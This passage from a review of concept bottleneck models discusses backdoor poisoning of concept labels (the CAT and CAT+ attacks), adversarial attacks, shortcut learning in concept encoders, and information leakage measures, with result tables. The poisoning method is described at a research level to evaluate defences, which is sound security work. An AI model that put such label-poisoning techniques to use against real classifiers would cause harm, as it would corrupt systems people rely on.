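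The need to forge an explanation also protects a network only if somebody reads the explanation. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) mentions the hypothesis that prototype networks might resist attacks better because the attacker has to manipulate the explanation too. The network in the study was trained on images of ballots and attacked with altered images, without a backdoor or access to its weights. Judged by accuracy alone, it was as vulnerable as ordinary networks. The attacks targeted only the prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person reading the explanations would have noticed anything wrong, but nobody is likely to read them when a machine counts thousands of ballots.

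### A trigger made of concept values

Lai and colleagues attacked concept bottleneck models through the concept labels of the training images. They argue that an attacker could access these labels because they often come from crowd workers or public checklists. In their scheme, the attacker alters the labels of a small share of the training images but does not control the training. For each of these images, the attacker sets a chosen group of concepts to fixed values and changes the class to a target class, but leaves the image unchanged.

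The head then learns to predict the target class from this combination of concept values. Since ordinary images rarely produce the combination, the model behaves almost normally on them. The paper's two versions of the attack, CAT and CAT+, differ in how they choose the concepts.

On the bird photographs, the trigger covered 20 of 116 concepts, and the unpoisoned model's accuracy was 80.70%. On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the trigger covered 17 of 85 concepts, and the unpoisoned model's accuracy was 84.68%. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

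| Data | Share of training images poisoned | CAT: accuracy | CAT: success | CAT+: accuracy | CAT+: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 80.39 | 24.36 | 80.26 | 77.65 |
| Birds | 5% | 78.22 | 35.90 | 78.82 | 87.51 |
| Birds | 10% | 75.03 | 59.28 | 75.53 | 93.01 |
| Animals | 2% | 83.00 | 31.43 | 82.87 | 25.32 |
| Animals | 5% | 80.87 | 50.03 | 80.62 | 45.37 |
| Animals | 10% | 76.13 | 64.80 | 76.99 | 65.32 |

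The first row is the most worrying because, with only 2% of the bird images poisoned, CAT+ made the model assign 77.65% of triggered cases to the target species while reducing accuracy by less than half a point. At 10%, the success rate rose to 93.01%, but accuracy fell by more than five points, which someone who knows how accurate such models usually are might well question. When Lai and colleagues picked the 20 concepts at random, the success rate never exceeded 5.78%, so the attack depends heavily on which concepts are chosen. The attack also worked, though less well, when they replaced the encoder with a vision transformer. With 10% poisoned, CAT+ reached 72.05%, and accuracy fell from 87.30% to 81.48%.

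This trigger always appears in the explanation, unlike one in the corner of an X-ray. The explanation lists the exact concept values that the head used, with the 20 trigger values among the other 96. It describes the computation correctly, but the reader can't tell from any single entry that these 20 values together activate the backdoor.

### How much the concept attack proves

Most of these success rates come from tests that an outsider could not carry out. Lai and colleagues let the model compute the concept values for a test photograph, overwrote 20 of them with the trigger, and passed the edited list to the head. They acknowledge that this is a controlled setting and that a real-world attacker could only change the image. The poisoning doesn't let such an attacker activate the backdoor, because the poisoned images look like all the others and no sticker would produce the trigger's combination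 of concept values.

Lai and colleagues trained a second network to alter each photograph slightly so that the encoder would produce the trigger values by itself. With the altered photographs, the success rate on the birds fell from 93.01% to 53.29%. These photographs scored 0.92 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The researchers call the changes largely imperceptible but list image similarity among the method's current limitations.

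An attack that works on half the images is still a serious threat. The attacker needs more than altered labels, though, because the second network learned from the victim model's concept outputs. An attacker who has those outputs could try to mislead the model without a backdoor. The poisoning clearly contributes, because the success rate with edited values rises from 57.70% when 1% of the images are poisoned to 93.01% when 10% are. But Lai and colleagues do not report how often the same altered photographs, or the same 20 edited values, would make an unpoisoned model predict the target species.

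The choice of head matters at least as much for readability. Lai and colleagues used a network with a hidden layer of 512 units instead of a weighted sum like the one in the knee table. For the birds, this head has about 162,000 weights, where a linear head would have 23,200. As in the knee model of Koh and colleagues, no concept has one fixed weight. With a linear head, the trigger would have to work through 20 weights for the target species, and a suspicious reader could list them and ask why those concepts count as evidence for that bird. A hidden layer can respond to the combination of trigger concepts without any one weight looking odd. The experiments therefore show that a backdoor can hide in a concept model with an unreadable head, but leave open whether it could hide in a model that people can read from end to end.

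A model with a linear head can still be easy to mislead. Sridhar (2026, *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*) trained unpoisoned concept models with linear heads on 15 bird species and calculated the smallest change in the concept values that would change the prediction. It was 0.46, about as much as moving one concept a little under halfway along its scale from 0 to 1. Sridhar also proposes a training method that raises this figure to over 4,200, but that cannot be a distance between real lists of concept values, because two lists of 312 values between 0 and 1 can be at most about 17.7 apart. A linear head shows which concepts determined the prediction, but the reader still has to check whether their values were right.

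The success rate also depends on the target species. Lai and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with 50 different targets, using 20 trigger concepts and poisoning 10% of the images each time. CAT+ succeeded between 0.03% and 95.11% of the time, with an average of 34%, and half of the species were below 23%. The 93.01% in the main results came from the species with the second-highest rate. CAT, supposedly the weaker version, averaged 31% and did better than CAT+ on 24 of the 50 species. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong species the model predicts can pick an easy target, but one who needs a particular species will often fail.

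This variation also undermines the paper's explanation of why birds were more vulnerable than animals. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of concepts, 312 for birds and 85 for animals, and suggest that detailed explanations may give attackers more room. But their bird model used only 116 concepts, because they had dropped the rarer ones. With a different target class, CAT+ succeeded 79.13% of the time on the animals, far above its average across bird species. On fruit photographs with just 58 concepts, CAT reached 97.22% with a trigger of eight concepts. More concepts may still make a model more vulnerable, but these results do not support that.

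Someone with access to the training data could also find this attack quite easily. The bird collection has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species. Poisoning 2% of them adds about 120 photographs to the target species, and poisoning 10% adds about 600. Counting the photographs per species would reveal that one has five or twenty times as many as the others. The imbalance doesn't explain the attack's success, because the randomly chosen concepts came with the same imbalance and achieved little. But because the imbalance is easy to spot, the attack mainly threatens people who receive a finished model and never see the labels.

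### Are concept models the safer choice?

In 2025, Baniecki and Biecek expected concept models to be more robust than prototype networks and recommended considering them for secure applications. Their main reason was that concepts have names, so people can compare them with the image. A dermatologist can check whether a lesion has an "irregular border", but has to guess what the network found when shown only a heatmap over part of the lesion. Baniecki and Biecek also thought that a fixed list of concepts leaves less room for shortcuts, or at least that any shortcuts would have names. They expected attacks on concept models to need more sophisticated methods, and suggested that attackers could target how concepts are generated and labelled.

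They added that nobody had yet published a backdoor attack on concept models, but *CAT* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Lai and colleagues, had been public since October 2024.

The recommendation seems to overestimate how hard it is to plant the backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek needed full control over the model to attack PIP-Net, but CAT needs only a few altered labels, at least to plant the backdoor. Standard defences did not help much. Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches trained models for planted triggers, flagged the wrong species, and *Guarding the Gate* (2024) had to propose a defence specifically for concept models.

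Their main argument, that people can check named concepts against the image, has not been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it properly. Lai and colleagues asked three experts to pick out the triggered concept lists, and the experts had little success, but they had been told not to rely on the photographs. The trigger should be easier to find with the photograph in view, because its 20 values are the same for every bird. Some will be right by accident, but a reader who checked all 20 would probably find several that do not fit the bird in the photograph. However, people who use such a model to save time are unlikely to check 116 values for each photograph.

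A stronger attack would combine the two designs by training the encoder of a concept model so that a patch in the corner of the image produces a believable list of concepts for the wrong class, much as the red herring does in PIP-Net. A benign mole with the patch would come out as "irregular border: 0.9, asymmetric shape: 0.8", and the head, even a linear one, would correctly add these up to "malignant". The only error would be in the match between the concepts and the mole, where a dermatologist could still see that the border is smooth. The list would contain no odd combination of concepts, and the head would have no strange weights. Neither Baniecki and Biecek nor Lai and colleagues ran this experiment. It would test the recommendation better than CAT does, because it attacks the step from image to concept, which the names are supposed to make checkable.

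## Does a concept's name tell you what the model looked at?

A dermatologist who sees the correct value "irregular border: 0.9" for a lesion cannot tell from it whether the encoder used the border. An encoder can reach the right value from another feature that usually accompanies irregular borders, and the explanation looks correct until a lesion has an irregular border without that feature. This can happen with ordinary training data, without an attacker.

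### What the training rewards

Training penalises only the difference between the encoder's value for "white wing" and the label, so the encoder can reduce the penalty by using any feature of the photograph that correlates with white wings in the data.

The bird dataset makes such substitutes easy to learn. All training photographs of a species have the same 112 attribute labels, as Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues noted in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). A photograph of a white-winged bird still has the label "white wing" when a branch hides the wing, so training rewards an encoder that infers the wing colour from the rest of the bird. An encoder that recognised each species by its beak could get every attribute right.

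Two concepts that nearly always occur together are enough to cause the problem. Suppose 1,000 training photographs divide as follows (the numbers are made up).

| | White wing | Dark wing |
|---|---|---|
| White belly | 400 | 10 |
| Dark belly | 10 | 580 |

The belly is large and usually visible, whereas a folded wing may show only its edge. Suppose the encoder learns to detect a white belly and puts the result into both the belly and wing slots. It gets the belly right in all 1,000 photographs and the wing right in 980, so anyone who measures concept accuracy finds 98% for the wing and sees no problem.

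Then somebody uses the model in a region where a common species has a white belly and dark wings. For one of these birds, the explanation reads "white belly: 0.97, white wing: 0.96". Suppose the head gives the two concepts weights of 1 and 2 and predicts a certain white-winged species when the weighted sum exceeds 2. The sum is 0.97 + 1.92 = 2.89, so the model predicts the wrong species. With the correct wing value, the sum would have been about 1. A reader who checked the wing in the photograph would catch this error, but checking every value for the 400 ordinary white-bellied birds would not have shown her that the encoder did not use the wing.

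*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) reports that test images that break such a pattern are common in benchmarks built to expose shortcuts but rare elsewhere.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) generalise this argument in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* Suppose s known concepts each predict another concept with an error rate of at most α, and each takes its informative value in at least a share β of the images. They state that a predictor can then infer the other concept from the known ones alone with an error rate of at most α + (1 − β)^s. With α = 0.02, β = 0.4 and eight such concepts, that is 3.7%. The formula is too optimistic for birds, because it counts near-copies of one concept separately, although eight of them carry little more information than one. Still, the more the concepts in a dataset overlap, the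 less an encoder needs to look for each one separately.

People also infer features they cannot see. An ornithologist who recognises a species by its head knows the colour of its hidden tail. But she would say that she had inferred it, whereas a concept value of 0.96 doesn't show whether the encoder detected the feature or inferred it.

The problem also affects concepts added after a network is trained. A concept probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to detect one concept, and some concept models use these probes as their concept layer. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that correlate with the concept but are not necessary for it.

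### Maps of the important pixels

Margeloiu and colleagues tested concept models for birds with saliency maps, a post hoc tool that colours each pixel by how strongly an output depends on it. They used training photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg with all three mapping methods. This happened whether they trained the model's encoder and head together or separately. The evidence is a set of example images, and they suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept models.

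Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a benchmark in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each concept in a photograph, they computed a map and drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around its highest point. The concept passed if the box contained the dataset's annotated location for the body part that the concept describes. The concept trustworthiness score is the percentage of passes, averaged over concepts.

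The original concept bottleneck design scored between 11.7 and 26.2, depending on which of eight encoders it used, and three later designs scored between 10.4 and 46.4. If the pictures were the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the box covered about a sixth of each, so a randomly placed box would have contained the right part about one time in six. The original design did no better than that with the three vision transformers, scoring 11.7 to 13.7.

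A low score can also mean that the map is poor. Huang and colleagues chose the mapping method that worked best for the older designs, but no mapping method reliably shows what a network used. A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the concept value changes.

### Covering the evidence

Huang and colleagues found that a model gave "forehead: gray" a probability of 86.4% for one photograph of a bird. When they removed the bird's head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

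Raman and colleagues ran this kind of test systematically. They blacked out the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's value moved on its scale from 0 to 1, then did the same with unrelated parts. An encoder that uses the right part should react strongly to the first change and hardly at all to the second. They also ran the test on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls, and on artificial pictures of triangles and squares, where the shape in one place gives no hint about the shape in another.

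The table gives the average change with the relevant part covered, then the change with an irrelevant part covered. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single value, and probabilistic models add an estimate of uncertainty. Label-free models get their concepts from language and vision-language models instead of human annotators.

| Model | Artificial shapes | Everyday scenes | Birds |
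|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.144 / 0.095 | 0.113 / 0.107 |
| Concept embedding | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.024 / 0.020 | 0.035 / 0.034 |
| Probabilistic | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.024 / 0.008 | 0.008 / 0.007 |
| Label-free | – | – | 0.053 / 0.052 |

In all four designs, covering the relevant part of a bird had almost the same effect as covering an unrelated part. The changes were also small, but that is less informative because any one bird lacks most of the attributes and their values start near zero. Filling the covered area with an average colour instead of black gave similar results. Raman and colleagues suggest that the encoder infers the tail's colour from the body and head.

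The original design behaved correctly on the artificial shapes. This supports the overlapping-concepts explanation, since the shapes are independent and the model can't learn one as a substitute for another. In a related test, Raman and colleagues compared real images that share one concept but differ in others. The shared concept's value varied less when the training data contained more combinations of concepts.

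Raman and colleagues also ran a harsher test on the artificial shapes, in which a search procedure could change every pixel outside the relevant region to move the concept's value as far as possible. The value moved by at least 0.4 on average even in the most resistant models, and by more than 0.9 with seven-layer encoders, although all the models classified the shapes perfectly. They recommend smaller encoders partly for this reason. But the original design, which did best when they covered shapes, got the worst possible score on this test, 1.000. The search seems to measure how easily someone can fool the encoder on purpose, which is weak evidence of what the encoder uses on ordinary pictures.

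Label-free models have shown the same weakness. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the region of each concept that was present in the picture. Two earlier label-free designs still gave the concept 87% and 90% of its original score on the bird images, and 94% and 99% on photographs of animals.

Comparing two trained models would not necessarily reveal that a concept's value depends on something other than what its name describes. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained several bird models independently and combined the encoder of one with the head of another. With full concept labels, accuracy fell by less than one point, so the encoders produce closely matching concept values. But they all learned from the same photographs and could have learned the same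 substitutes for the named features.

### Small changes to the picture

If a model uses the same image feature to predict two concepts, changing that feature should affect both predictions. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, found some evidence of this in a model that classifies traffic signs. The model predicts attributes such as colour and shape, with a separate small network for each. When they altered the pixels slightly to make the model misjudge one attribute, its accuracy on the other attributes also fell sharply. Diamond-shaped signs in their data are always white, so they suspect that the model had learned to use one property as evidence for the other.

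The spread also weakened the defence being tested, which tolerates a few wrong attributes, much as a spelling checker can recover a word from a few wrong letters. If the attribute lists of every two classes differ in at least d places, the method can tolerate (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. For the traffic signs d is 3, so it can tolerate one error, but an attack on one attribute usually damaged several. On pictures of five separate digits, where d is 5, the method kept accuracy above 80% under an attack that pushed the undefended version below 40%. On the traffic signs, its advantage shrank as the attacks grew stronger. Training on pictures in which one randomly chosen attribute had been attacked reduced the spread.

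For linear heads, Sridhar calculated the smallest distance the concept values must move to change the prediction. The distance to a rival species is the predicted species' lead over it, divided by the length of the difference between their weight lists. The attackability score is 1 divided by the smallest such distance. In the white-wing example, the total of 2.89 exceeds the threshold by 0.89, and the weights 1 and 2 have length √5. The distance is therefore 0.40 and the attackability about 2.5. Lowering the wing value from 0.96 to 0.60 and the belly value from 0.97 to 0.79 would change the prediction.

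His defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training objective that rewards larger distances. The table shows some of the strengths he tried.

| Strength of the added term | Accuracy (%) | Attackability | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 2.196 | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3 | 1.736 | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 0.070 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 0.000 | 4,249.58 |

The paper's summary combines the distance of over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, but these figures come from different models. The model with the impossible distance lost 10.6 points of accuracy. The recommended model lost 2 points and reached a distance of 14.3, which is still hard to believe because it would mean completely changing about 204 of the 312 attributes.

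The defence also does little for the step from image to concept. As Sridhar describes the procedure, he computes the added term from the labelled concept values, so it trains only the head, and an encoder that infers the wing from the belly would go on doing so. He argues that a larger distance between concept lists forces an attacker to change the pixels more, and proves that the change must be at least the distance divided by L, the encoder's greatest sensitivity to its input. Without a figure for L, we can't tell how large that change is. His evidence from altered pictures is two birds, whose predictions flipped in the ordinary model and stayed the same in the defended one.

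### Tying concepts to regions

Huang and colleagues traced the low scores in their benchmark to the original model averaging the encoder's output over the whole picture before it predicts any concept, which mixes evidence from all regions. They replaced the average with 2,000 prototypes, each scored by its best-matching cell in the encoder's output, as in ProtoPNet. A concept's value is a weighted sum of these scores.

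They also added three training penalties. The first keeps the pattern of similarities between cells close to that in an earlier layer, which is nearer to the pixels. The second requires the encoder's output to flip or rotate with the picture. The third pulls together the maps of concepts that describe the same body part and pushes apart the maps of the others. None needs annotations of where the parts are. The table gives trustworthiness scores, followed by accuracy in per cent.

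| Model | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-161 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 21.1 / 79.1 | 26.2 / 80.4 | 11.7 / 81.5 |
| With prototypes | 43.2 / 80.3 | 45.1 / 82.2 | 30.2 / 83.5 |
| With prototypes and all three penalties | 70.5 / 81.1 | 65.4 / 82.6 | 42.4 / 83.7 |

Across all eight encoders, the full method scored an average of 40 points higher than the original design, and it was more accurate. Part of the gain may come from the measurement, because the new model supplies its own maps while the older ones need a post hoc tool. The penalty on map positions also acts directly on what the benchmark measures. The better evidence is that concept accuracy fell significantly when Huang and colleagues covered the relevant parts, much more than it did without the three penalties.

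A reader of this model can check whether the highlighted region is the wing, but she has to trust that the map is complete, since it combines only the ten most important of the 2,000 prototypes. She also has to trust that the encoder responded to the wing's colour and not to something else in the same place, such as the compression in the JPEG experiment.

Jeon and colleagues wanted the same for models without human concept labels. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to find the patches that fit each concept, and trained the encoder to rely on those patches. On the birds, the highlighted area contained the annotated part for 72% of concepts, compared with 65% and 54% for the two earlier designs. But when they blacked out the concept's region, the new model kept 79% of the concept's score on the birds and 66% on photographs of skin disease. The method also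 depends on CLIP matching patches to phrases correctly, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases.

### Tying concepts to pictures

Two methods from 2026 try to show what a concept represents in the model as well as where it appears in the image. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator trained on skin lesions or chest X-rays. An encoder translates each image into the generator's internal code, and the model predicts the concepts from that code. To explain a concept, the method shifts the code in the direction that strengthens or weakens that concept, generates the altered image, and marks the pixels that changed.

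This would expose the encoder in the bird example, because strengthening "white wing" would whiten the belly. But the marking procedure can hide other cues. At each step it keeps at most the 5% of pixels that changed most, and it drops any change of less than 5 on the 255-step scale. The marked region is therefore always small, and a faint change across the whole picture would not appear in it. The reader also depends on the generator to draw whatever the concept responds to.

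The method predicted concepts about as well as the best existing models, with an average F1 score (which penalises both missed and false detections) of 63% on the skin lesions and 39% on the X-rays. Fang and colleagues support their claim of better localisation with example images. They could have measured it on the skin lesions, since that dataset has the relevant regions annotated.

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) give every concept a set of pictures instead. A separate network first cuts the image into parts, such as a face's hair or a single object. The model matches each part to its stored prototypes and takes the concept values from the best match. A table lists every prototype's picture next to its concepts, so a reader can go through it once and look for mismatches. If a picture of a 2 has the concept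 "digit is 5", the reader can correct the entry or delete the prototype.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested such repairs by training a model on pairs of coloured digits with deliberately wrong concept labels. Deleting the bad prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test data from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Here the design exposed the flaw, and the repair needed no retraining. The defect was easy to see, though, because the wrong label appeared next to a plain picture of a digit.

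The design also limits what information can be hidden in a prototype. The model computes each prototype's list of numbers afresh from its picture, so the list cannot contain information that the picture lacks. It may still contain information that a person would not notice in the picture, which was the problem with compressed photographs in ProtoPNet. The model blacks out everything outside a part before matching it, so the background cannot affect the match directly. It can still influence which part is selected, because the network that cuts out the parts sees the whole image.

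For the birds, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as one part. Accuracy was about the same as with the original design (63.4% and 63.6% for species, 90.0% and 89.9% for concepts), but the guarantee about the background no longer excludes anything. A bird with a white belly and dark wings could still match a prototype with a white belly and white wings, and would then receive "white wing" along with the prototype's other concepts. The reader could at least compare the prototype's picture with the bird and see that the wings differ.

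## Can a concept layer pass on information its labels do not name?

An encoder that judges a bird's wing by its belly sometimes gets the wing wrong, and a reader can catch the error by looking at the wing. A concept value can also be right every time and still mislead if its exact size depends on something the concept's name does not cover.

Suppose every knee X-ray in a collection shows bone spurs and some carry a hospital's marker. The encoder outputs 0.95 for "bone spurs" when the marker is present and 0.60 when it is not. A radiologist correctly reads both values as "yes". The head predicts a severe case if 10c − 7.5 is above zero, where c is the concept value, so it predicts a severe case only when the marker is present.

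| X-ray | Bone spurs visible | Value from the encoder | 10c − 7.5 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With marker | yes | 0.95 | +2.0 | severe |
| Without marker | yes | 0.60 | −1.5 | mild |

The marker determines the label, yet concept accuracy is 100% at the usual cut-off of 0.5. If the model has only one concept, an attentive reader might ask why a score of 0.60 for bone spurs should count against a severe case. But training could spread the same effect over dozens of scores in a model with 112 concepts, raising each by a few hundredths when the marker is present, so that no single score would look odd.

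Correcting the concept does not help either. If the radiologist sees the spurs clearly and raises their score from 0.60 to 1, the total becomes 2.5 and the prediction switches to severe, although nothing about the patient has changed.

### Why graded values leak

Training the encoder together with the head encourages it to learn such values, because the marker helps predict the label. Margeloiu and colleagues, whose saliency maps had cast doubt on concept predictors, suggested training the encoder first, on the concept labels alone.

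Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that a concept layer can pass on information its labels do not name. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using pictures of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was "no" for every picture. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept values. It should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time.

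When the encoder classifies a picture as not a 4, the value it outputs depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so the value preserves part of the picture's position among the other pictures. Position along the single direction in which the digits vary most was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to four clusters of points. The concept is whether a cluster lies in the upper half of the plane. The last column gives the output of an encoder that squeezes the height onto a scale from 0 to 1.

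| Height of the cluster | Concept "upper half" | Label | Value from the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| −1 | no | 1 | 0.27 |
| −2 | no | 0 | 0.12 |

Each half contains one cluster of each label, so the concept doesn't help predict the label. But the four values differ, and a head can learn which label goes with each. In the experiment, the head predicted the label correctly 86% of the time with graded ("soft") values and 50% of the time after they were rounded to yes or no ("hard" values).

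Rounding would also remove the hospital marker, since 0.95 and 0.60 both become 1, but it discards the encoder's legitimate uncertainty too. Lockhart and colleagues built a second dataset in which points with one label were equally likely to have the concept or not, so uncertainty about the concept identifies the label. Soft values gave 99.7% accuracy on this dataset and hard values gave 51.9%. As a compromise, they ran the encoder many times with randomly chosen units switched off, rounded each result and averaged them. This reached 95.2% on the second dataset and stayed at 49.7% on the four clusters, where any gain would have been leakage.

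### Concepts that mean nothing

If soft values carry this much information, a concept's meaning may hardly matter for accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. They divided the space of possible pictures with random planes, and each concept recorded which side of one plane a picture fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

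| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%. The 78.3% for hard values is not leakage in the strict sense, because the random labels themselves contain enough information about the digits to reach it. Rounding therefore guarantees that the head receives only the information in the labels, but a person may not be able to use that information.

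In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in recent label-free models. They replaced the concepts with random strings of letters in one test and with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law in another. Accuracy on a task with 100 kinds of images stayed above 85% in both tests, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same encoder's features.

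In many of these models, each concept value is a weighted sum of the image features, and each class total is a weighted sum of the concept values. Each class total is therefore also a weighted sum of the features, so the concept layer can pass on information its labels do not name. Suppose there are two features, a and b, and the concept layer computes "jurisprudentes" = a + b and "record" = a − b. The head can recover a as half the sum of the two values and b as half their difference, then classify as if the concepts did not exist. A layer with 2,500 random strings as concepts gives the head plenty of values to do this with.

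Tapli and colleagues therefore added a non-linear step to the encoder so that the two sums no longer merge. Accuracy with random strings then fell by about 25 points, which they consider proof that predictions now depend on the concepts. But their model reached about 85% with sensible concepts, so it must still have reached roughly 60% with random strings, while guessing would give 1%. They also trained the head to imitate the ordinary linear classifier, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%. They acknowledge that the resulting models still need to be checked for leakage.

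The other proposal is to test a concept list before training. The test measures how evenly each image's scores spread over its 100 highest-scoring concepts. A perfectly even spread gives 4.61, and lower is better. On the 100-class task, random strings scored 4.57 and sensible concepts 3.66. On the birds, random strings scored 4.55 and the human-made attributes 4.31, so the test separates good lists from bad ones less clearly there.

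Even a sensible concept can have a value that depends more on the picture's class than on what is in the picture. Label-free models often take their concept values from CLIP. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for pictures of the same class with and without a given concept. CLIP failed to tell them apart in 40 to 50% of cases, and often gave the higher score to pictures without the concept.

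### Measuring the excess

Two 2025 papers used information theory to measure leakage. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, measured in bits. The mutual information I(c; y) is how much knowing the concept c reduces that uncertainty. If half of the knee X-rays are severe, H(y) is 1 bit. Since every X-ray shows bone spurs, knowing the true concept doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If the marker appears on all severe cases and no others, knowing the encoder's value ĉ removes all of it.

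Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define concepts-task leakage, or task leakage for short, as the excess

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

averaged over all concepts. The knee model scores 1, the maximum. If the marker appeared on 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, it would score 0.53.

Their second score measures leakage between concepts by taking how much information two learned values share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting what the two labels share. Suppose that, for the made-up birds in the previous section, an encoder writes the belly's colour into both the belly and wing slots. The two values then share all their information, but the labels already share about 86%, so the score is only 0.14. The score can therefore be low even when one concept's value completely replaces another's, and this is most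 likely where concepts overlap and substitution is easiest.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses a different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information the predicted concepts give about the label once the true concepts are known. This avoids two weaknesses of the Parisini score. If a learned value loses 0.3 bits of legitimate information and gains 0.3 bits of illegitimate information, the difference between that score's two terms is zero. The score also takes one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of values contains.

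Parisini and colleagues tested their scores on pairs of models that ordinary evaluation could not distinguish. The last column of the table shows how much label accuracy a model loses to leakage when somebody replaces all its concept values with the true ones, compared with a new head trained on the true concepts. λ is the weight of the concept error in training, and "logit" models pass on the raw concept score without squeezing it between 0 and 1.

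| Data | Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Label accuracy (%) | Loss after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Table of numbers | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.4 |

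The two models for 3D shapes both look perfect, but one loses two thirds of its accuracy when a person supplies the correct concepts. The leakage scores were enough to identify the worse model in all three pairs, and they were close to zero for hard models, as they should be. Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and accuracy loss after correction ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on 3D shapes, and was 0.72 on birds. However, Parisini and colleagues point out that a large accuracy loss proves leakage, but a small one does not rule it out.

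The evidence for the other measure is thinner. Makonnen and colleagues generated artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, and constructed the "predicted" concepts themselves instead of training a model to produce them. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the leakage fell, most steadily when they were computed with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. The researchers leave real data to future work, apart from a preliminary check on trained models. Both measures also need true concept labels, which someone who receives only a finished model may not have.

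### Which designs leak more

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to compare design choices. Leakage fell as they raised λ, but it never reached zero, and training often failed at values above about 10. Even at their best, logit models leaked more than soft ones, because an unbounded number can carry more extra information than a probability. Removing a large part of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The labels are then no longer enough to predict the answer, so the encoder passes the missing information through the remaining values.

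A simple head can also increase leakage. When the label depended non-linearly on the concepts, models with a linear head leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the encoder had to compute the non-linear part that the head could not. Choosing a linear head for readability can therefore make the concept values harder to interpret, even though the calculation is easier to follow.

Concept embedding models leak because of how they represent concepts. For each concept, the encoder produces one list of numbers for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the concept's probability. The probability is trained to match the concept's label, but the lists may contain anything else that helps predict the task label. When researchers removed up to 90% of the bird concepts, the models' accuracy stayed essentially the same. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision,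 which reduces leakage in ordinary concept models, increased leakage between concepts in concept embedding models.

Correcting concepts is not a reliable test for these models. During training, they sometimes receive a concept's true value, and they can learn to put more information about the label into the list for the true state than into the other list. A later correction improves the prediction partly because it gives the head this information. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on the birds dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on the other three.

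### Training the extra information away

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the unlabeled information in a concept layer to the training objective. The objective requires each unit to predict its concept but does not limit what else the unit encodes. A unit could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

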